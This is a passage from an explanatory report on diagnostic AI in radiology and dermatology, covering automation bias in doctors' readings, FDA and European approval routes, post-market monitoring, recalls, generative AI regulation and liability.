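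The radiologists in the Agarwal study moved their estimates towards the software's probability when they could see it, but not when they had seen it for the same patient weeks earlier. This is mildly reassuring for experienced doctors. Learners may be more vulnerable, because they have less knowledge to set against the software's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports experiments in which participants learned to classify invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI system. Warnings about the system's errors reduced how much of its bias they adopted. The diseases were fictitious, so the results may not apply to trained doctors.

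*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a June 2026 study of radiology residents, found that those who changed their reading often did so because the software had pointed out something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the software more than their own judgement. This is a reason for concern about training, because residents can learn by looking again at what the software marked but get no practice when it only reassures them.

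### When a doctor's check catches errors

Hospitals usually rely on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. This works best when the mistake is a false alarm. A mark on a harmless area shows the reader where to look, and an experienced reader can reject it, as the most experienced readers of the brain scans did. In the study by Taib and colleagues, specificity on mammograms with false marks even rose, from 21% to 39%. The software showed a score beside each mark, so low scores may have reassured the readers.

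Checking the software's answer works much less well when the software misses something, because no mark prompts a second look. To catch the miss, the reader would have to search the whole image as carefully as without the software. Eye-tracking showed a slight tendency to search less carefully. For cancers that the software had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second when they used it, compared with 0.47 without it.

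Taib and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to set thresholds that keep missed cancers to a minimum. However, readers also spent longer on mammograms with more marks. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), they took a median of 25 seconds when there were no marks and 34 seconds when there were four or more.

A doctor can also read the image correctly and still act on the software's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, from October 2026, residents graded breast images and recommended what to do next after seeing wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they changed the recommendation to fit the wrong estimate. A hospital that audited only the grades would miss these errors.

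Researchers have proposed several ways to improve how doctors check the software's answers, but the evidence for most of them is weak. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. But Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities, and radiologists still did worse when the software was unsure. The researchers also offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference. This suggests that carelessness was not the main problem, although a bonus is not the same as responsibility for a patient.

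Warnings helped in the experiments with invented tissue samples, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Having doctors form an opinion from the image before they see the software's advice doesn't prevent automation bias. The Korean trainees gave their own diagnosis first and still abandoned 12 correct ones. In one part of the Agarwal study, 35 radiologists read 50 cases alone and then again with the software, and the order of reading made no detectable difference to the quality of their diagnoses. Reading the image first does leave a record of the doctor's initial diagnosis, so a hospital can count how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's advice.

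### Dividing cases between doctor and software

Agarwal and colleagues propose giving each case either to the software or to a radiologist, and rarely to both. They calculated the best division for airspace opacity, a broad class of cloudy patches in the lung, assuming that a reading costs $10 of a radiologist's time. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the software should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more of the cases in which the software is unsure. They never take part in more than about 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the software's output. An ideal reasoner would nearly always benefit from seeing it, so the advice to withhold it applies only as long as radiologists combine the evidence badly, which better training could change.

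In the MASAI trial a radiologist still read every mammogram, but under the division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues calculated, nobody would look at the X-rays the software decides. The safety of that division would depend on whether the software is right when it is confident and whether its probabilities stay accurate at a new hospital. They did not stay accurate when Chapagai and colleagues moved a network to Stanford.

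The calculation also covers one finding at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the division of cases from readings radiologists had already made, and did not test it in practice. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases the software could not settle may read them differently, for instance by expecting disease more often.

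## What regulators ask for before and after approval

A company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays or skin lesions needs legal permission, which covers only the use the company names. Neither Stanford group reported seeking permission for its 2017 network, and neither network went on sale. A failed application could have gone unnoticed, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the devices it authorises but generally does not disclose applications that fail. Dermatology Times describes three AI skin cancer devices as reaching the US market by 2024 (MelaFind, Nevisense and DermaSensor), and all three rely on their own sensors rather than ordinary photographs.

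Researchers can publish a paper about diagnostic software without the FDA's permission. The agency's authority begins when a company offers the software for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, and even then it often chooses not to regulate low-risk programs such as weight logs and medication reminders (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises doctors, but not programs that analyse medical images, so both 2017 networks would have counted as medical devices if a company had offered them for diagnosis.

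### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (bandages, for instance), class II and class III (heart valves). Most diagnostic software belongs to class II and reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which takes its name from a section of the law. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate:

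1. The company chooses a predicate and shows that the new device has the same intended use.
2. It compares the technology. If the new device works differently, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness.
3. It submits tests showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. The FDA clears the device, puts the application on hold while it asks for more data, or finds that the two are not equivalent.

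FDA (2025), a letter to the Australian company Annalise-AI about its software for sorting scans, is a typical result. The agency found the software substantially equivalent to its predicates, the earlier devices it was compared with, and placed it in class II. A predicate may itself have reached the market because it resembled an earlier device, and this chain can go back several generations. The company does not have to show at any stage that patients do better.

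If no predicate exists, a company whose device carries low to moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges the evidence for the device itself. If the FDA grants the request, it writes a new regulation for that type of device, with "special controls" that every later device of the type must meet, and other companies can use the first one as a predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, and the company must supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

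### What chest X-ray software has to show

The FDA groups software that looks for disease on scans by the job it does. Carey lists the regulations in AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The last column of the table simplifies the special controls.

| Type of software | Job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection aid (21 CFR 892.2070) | Marks suspicious areas | Doctors read better with it than without it |
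| Diagnosis aid (892.2060) | Scores a lesion that the doctor has picked out | Doctors diagnose better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Does both | Doctors do better with it at both |
| Triage (892.2080) | Moves urgent cases up the queue | The software's own accuracy, and the time it saves |

The 2017 comparison between CheXNet and four radiologists would not have met the main requirement for a detection aid, because none of the radiologists saw the software's output. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which used later software from the same Stanford group, is closer to what the FDA wants. It found no significant average gain in accuracy, so a company submitting such a result for a detection aid would probably have failed.

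Triage, the use Jeremy Irvin suggested for CheXNet, has an easier test because a triage product does not have to make radiologists more accurate. The FDA created the triage class in February 2018, three months after the CheXNet paper, when it authorised software that alerts specialists to possible strokes. According to *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, technical tests may be enough for simple measuring software, while detection and diagnosis products often need a clinical performance assessment.

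HealthPNX, which the Israeli company Zebra Medical Vision brought to market in 2019, flags chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. According to the FDA's public summary, the company tested it on 588 stored X-rays and measured a sensitivity and a specificity of about 93% each. About a quarter of those X-rays showed a pneumothorax. If only 1% did, about one alert in eight would be correct at the same accuracy. The test did not measure whether patients with a collapsed lung were treated sooner. Finding that out would take a clinical trial, which 510(k) clearance does not require. In LungIMPACT, a trial of this kind, faster reports did not lead to earlier cancer diagnoses.

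DeepHealth's Chest XRay, cleared in September 2026, is a detection aid, so its users' accuracy matters more than its own. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes it as reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products based on a foundation model. The clearance covers four categories of finding, and the company would normally need a new submission to add a fifth, even if the underlying model already recognised it well.

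### DermaSensor's conditions

DermaSensor took the De Novo route, and FDA (2024) limits its use to doctors without training in skin cancer diagnosis. They may use it on a lesion they already find suspicious, in a patient aged 40 or over, to help decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. They may not use it to confirm a diagnosis or as the only basis for one. The smartphone app for the public envisioned in the 2017 announcement would have been a different device and would have needed different evidence.

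According to the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's special controls for this type of device require doctors to be more accurate with it than without it, so the company needed studies of doctors as well as the main accuracy trial. In one study, doctors missed 9% of skin cancers with the device and 18% without it (Targeted Oncology, 2024). Other work found that clinicians referred more patients to a dermatologist when using the device, 94% compared with 81% without it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from referring more patients, which doctors can do without a device.

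Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* reports that, as a condition of authorisation, the manufacturer must test the device further after release in patients who represent the US population, including groups with limited representation. These tests address a gap in the evidence, but because they come after release, doctors could use the device on dark skin before anyone had properly measured its accuracy there.

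An app for dermatologists would face a lower barrier today than in 2017. MelaFind and Nevisense both needed premarket approval as class III devices. In March 2026, the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* moved these types to class II, where a company can apply for 510(k) clearance if it meets the special controls. A successor to the Stanford classifier might now cite one of these devices as its predicate, provided the FDA accepted that reading photographs raised no new kind of question.

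### How many devices, and how much evidence

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, last updated on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026), has 1,614 entries. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 in radiology, or 76%. Annual authorisations rose from 27 in 2017 to 335 in 2025. The FDA authorised 1,553 of the listed devices through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

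The total is a poor measure of how many programs diagnose disease. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that hosts the list, says that the list is not comprehensive and that staff find entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The "Radiology" heading also covers scanners and programs that sharpen images or measure organs. According to a company statement on Business Wire, the types of software that detect, diagnose or triage made up about 15% of the list in late 2025, which would be around 200 products.

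Researchers have used the FDA's public summaries to try to judge the evidence behind the entries. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the company had reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the test began. For 93, there was no public report of a test at more than one site, and only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices and found that race or ethnicity was reported for 3.6%.

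These counts probably overstate the gap. The FDA warns that its summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, so a company might have tested its software at five hospitals and published nothing about it. The difference hardly matters to a hospital choosing software, because it can't see unpublished tests. It can't tell from the summary whether the threshold is likely to suit its patients, or whether the test patients with pneumothorax already had chest drains.

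### Recalls and incident reports

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), in JAMA Health Forum, followed 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. This is a reason to want better tests before release, although the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as company size and how widely hospitals used the product. Some recalls are also minor, since the term covers software updates as well as withdrawals.

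Incident reports provide even less information. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports.

Incident reports can't show that the other products rarely fail, because the reporting system depends on somebody noticing a failure, such as a pump that stops or a screen that goes blank. If software misses a nodule, the radiologist may miss it too, and when the cancer appears a year later the hospital has little reason to trace it back to the software. A network that fails on a subgroup would produce no distinct incident, only slightly more missed cases spread over many hospitals. The FDA made much the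 same argument in April 2026, when it rejected the claim that radiologists can readily spot a decline in performance. Carey reports that nobody may know a patient's true diagnosis until after the software's error has caused harm.

### Software that changes

Both 2017 networks were "locked," meaning their adjustable values stayed fixed after training and the same image would always give the same output. Nearly all cleared image software works this way. But a locked program can still become less accurate, a problem engineers call drift, if the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, a clinic changes its cameras, or the mix of patients shifts.

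Retraining the software is the obvious way to correct a weakness, but it produces what is in effect a new device. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires another 510(k), so a company might leave a known weakness in place to avoid another review.

Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The law firm King & Spalding has summarised the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024. The company submits the plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will collect data, retrain and test for each change, what results the new version must reach, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again.

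A plan for a chest X-ray detector might allow the company to add training images from new types of scanner, as long as the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed test set and in each age group. It could not allow the company to add a new disease. The guidance also covers changes that differ from one site to another. These would suit the problem Chapagai and colleagues found, where a network still ranked patients well at Stanford but its thresholds no longer worked. The company would then have to state in the plan how many local cases it needs before it moves a threshold.

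Radiology got a device type with a predetermined change control plan before most other fields did. An order in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's daily journal of rules, codifies this type of measuring software. The order took effect in June 2026, but the classification dates from February 2023.

### Who checks at each hospital

Somebody has to notice when a device's performance falls between approved changes. The FDA regulates manufacturers and has little control over how hospitals use the products they buy, and no general US rule requires a hospital to test software on its own patients. In September 2025, years after hospitals had begun using these devices, the agency asked the public how to measure their performance in use, including which events should trigger a new assessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

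In their 2023 UK evaluation of DERM, the skin lesion software, Thomas and colleagues also wrote that regulators in both countries required companies to monitor devices after release but did not specify what data to collect, how often, or how to analyse it. The company's own audits found that staff had taken a small number of pictures with a type of dermatoscope that the company had not approved for DERM, a problem that a test on stored images would not have revealed.

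Local monitoring is also limited by the small number of cases. DERM's second version assessed 18 confirmed melanomas at West Suffolk in about half a year and caught all of them. If its true sensitivity there fell from 95% to 85%, the expected number of misses among 18 melanomas would rise from about one to about three. A hospital that raised the alarm at three misses would catch the decline only about half the time, and would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time when nothing had changed. These rates assume that the hospital finds the missed melanomas, which requires following up patients whom the software cleared. One hospital would take too long to detect such a decline alone, so it would have to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same version. Pooling, however, could hide a fault that affects only one of them.

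### Generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to Mesko. Software that drafts X-ray reports is the most likely candidate in radiology, and the products from Aidoc and Harrison.ai have "breakthrough" designation. The designation gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority in review, but it does not mean the FDA has found the product safe or effective.

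Report-drafting software doesn't fit the existing classes well. A detection aid looks for a fixed list of findings, so a tester can count hits and misses for each. MedTech Dive notes that generative devices may accept open-ended inputs, do several tasks and give variable outputs, and can invent findings that look authentic. The limits of their intended use are also harder to define.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about such devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sets out its main ideas. The first is a grid that judges risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from only informing, through directing an action or taking one under supervision, to acting alone. The FDA also models testing on the way doctors qualify. A device would first take standard benchmark tests and then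 be checked on clinical cases, for instance by running silently alongside normal care. Once on the market, it would be re-examined periodically.

A chest X-ray report drafted by software would fall somewhere in the middle of the grid, since a radiologist must check and sign it. The experiments on doctors suggest that this placement overestimates how much supervision helps, because even experienced readers often overlook what the software has left out. Benchmarks can also miss failures. Two of the vision-language models that Kale and Bajwa tested never detected a collapsed lung, and a benchmark would reveal such a failure only if the FDA required results for each diagnosis and enough cases of each.

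The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Its reluctance is reasonable because monitoring is the weakest part of the present system. A company could win early release by promising to watch for errors that neither it nor the hospital can reliably detect.

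Other questions remain open:

- Lenz observes that the paper does not explain how a company should set the pass mark for a device whose outputs vary, and thinks that this should come before any discussion of methods.
- Many products will run on a foundation model from another company, which may update it. Katten, a law firm, draws attention to the need to monitor both layers. The FDA is considering confidential files in which the model's supplier could lodge technical details for device makers to cite.
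- The agency may lack the legal power to impose some of this. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves that question aside, and states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October.

### The European Union

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. The regulation puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The company must present a clinical evaluation and then keep it up to date.

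The older rules were much looser and let many companies place diagnostic software in class I and certify it themselves, with no outside check. Transitional provisions let some of these products stay on sale until the end of 2028 if the company has applied for a new certificate and makes no significant change to the design. An older product may therefore carry a European mark even though nobody outside the company has reviewed its evidence. European certificates now also allow some uses that no US clearance for chest X-rays or mammograms allows, such as the autonomous reporting of normal images by Oxipit's and Vara's software.

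The AI Act adds further requirements for AI in any medical device that a notified body must assess, which it classes as "high-risk". These cover the quality and representativeness of training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Hospitals must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software, monitor it and tell the supplier about risks. These duties would partly fill the gap in local monitoring.

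The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later, as part of a reform of the device rules, it proposed that these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws. The risk is that the change would also remove the requirements on training data and hospital monitoring, which the device rules state only in general terms.

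### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices, and approved bodies certify them. DERM's history shows how much a device's class matters. It began sorting patients at the two hospitals in July 2021 as a class I device with a European mark. According to Thomas and colleagues, it became the first AI device for dermatology with UK class IIa certification in June 2022, after an approved body had examined the company's quality system and technical documents. The certificate did not require a dermatologist to review the cases that DERM marked for discharge. The company and hospitals added that check themselves.

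UK rules in force since June 2025 set out in more detail how manufacturers must monitor devices and shorten the deadline for reporting serious incidents. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care.

Once a product can be sold, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) considers whether the National Health Service (NHS) should buy it, based on benefit to patients and cost. In 2025 it conditionally recommended DERM for three years, for adults on the urgent skin cancer pathway, while hospitals collect more evidence, including on black and brown skin. It did not recommend Moleanalyzer-pro, the product that scale bars misled in the tests by Winkler and colleagues, and asked for more research. In 2023 NICE had reached the same verdict on software that looks for lung cancer in X-rays requested by family doctors, saying that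 hospitals should use it only in research, and LungIMPACT's results supported that caution three years later.

### Who pays when the software is wrong

Liability is largely unsettled. In the United States, a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis would usually sue the doctor, and the court would compare the doctor's care with what a competent colleague would have done. A patient can also sue the manufacturer, but whether the claim can proceed depends partly on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most claims under state law, but in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) it had allowed such claims against a device with 510(k) clearance. Only 21 of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list went through premarket approval, so few manufacturers have that protection. Patients would still have to prove that the software was defective,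 and US courts have not agreed on whether software alone counts as a product.

The presence of software may change how jurors see the doctor. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to judge a fictional case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When the software had flagged the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the software had missed it too. Mock jurors in an online study face none of the pressures of a trial, but a radiologist who expected such verdicts would have a reason to follow alerts she believes are false.

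The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive deals only with defective products, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on negligence involving AI, so each country's law still governs claims against a hospital or doctor.

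### Too lax or too slow

In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising, acting for Harrison.ai, asked the FDA to exempt radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review in certain cases. Under the proposal, a company that already had one clearance of the relevant type could release further products without a new review if it followed the usual technical requirements and had a plan for monitoring them. Harrison.ai argued that the US route was "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI" and that US patients were losing out to patients in other countries, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

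The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them against the exemption. Radiologists objected even though they had the most to gain from new tools. RSNA (2026), the comment from the Radiological Society of North America, accepts some of the complaints about the current process but opposes the exemption. The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. Its strongest argument was that, over several years, it had put every application under one of these product codes on hold, in each case partly because of flaws in the test methods or results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software, so experience with one product had evidently not taught them to test the next one properly. The agency pointed companies to change control plans instead. It published a further notice under the petition's title on 16 September.

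The FDA's figure is harder to use as a measure of benefit. A hold shows that reviewers found a flaw, but not that the flaw would have hurt anyone, and every hold also delayed a product. Formal review took 11 months of the eight years between DermaSensor's first meeting with the agency in 2016 and its authorisation in January 2024. Most of the rest went on developing the device and gathering evidence, including a main study that began enrolling patients in mid-2020. A lighter review would not have shortened that work unless the FDA had also accepted less evidence.

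The harm from delaying a product depends on whether it works, which 510(k) tests rarely establish. If regulators had demanded randomised trials first, hospitals in England would not have spent money on X-ray alerts that left the time to a lung cancer diagnosis unchanged. But women in Sweden and elsewhere would have waited until 2026 for mammography software that finds more cancers at screening. NICE's three-year recommendation for DERM is meant to avoid both mistakes by letting hospitals use the software while its evidence is still incomplete. This approach depends on hospitals collecting the missing data and on NICE being willing to withdraw its support if the results are poor.
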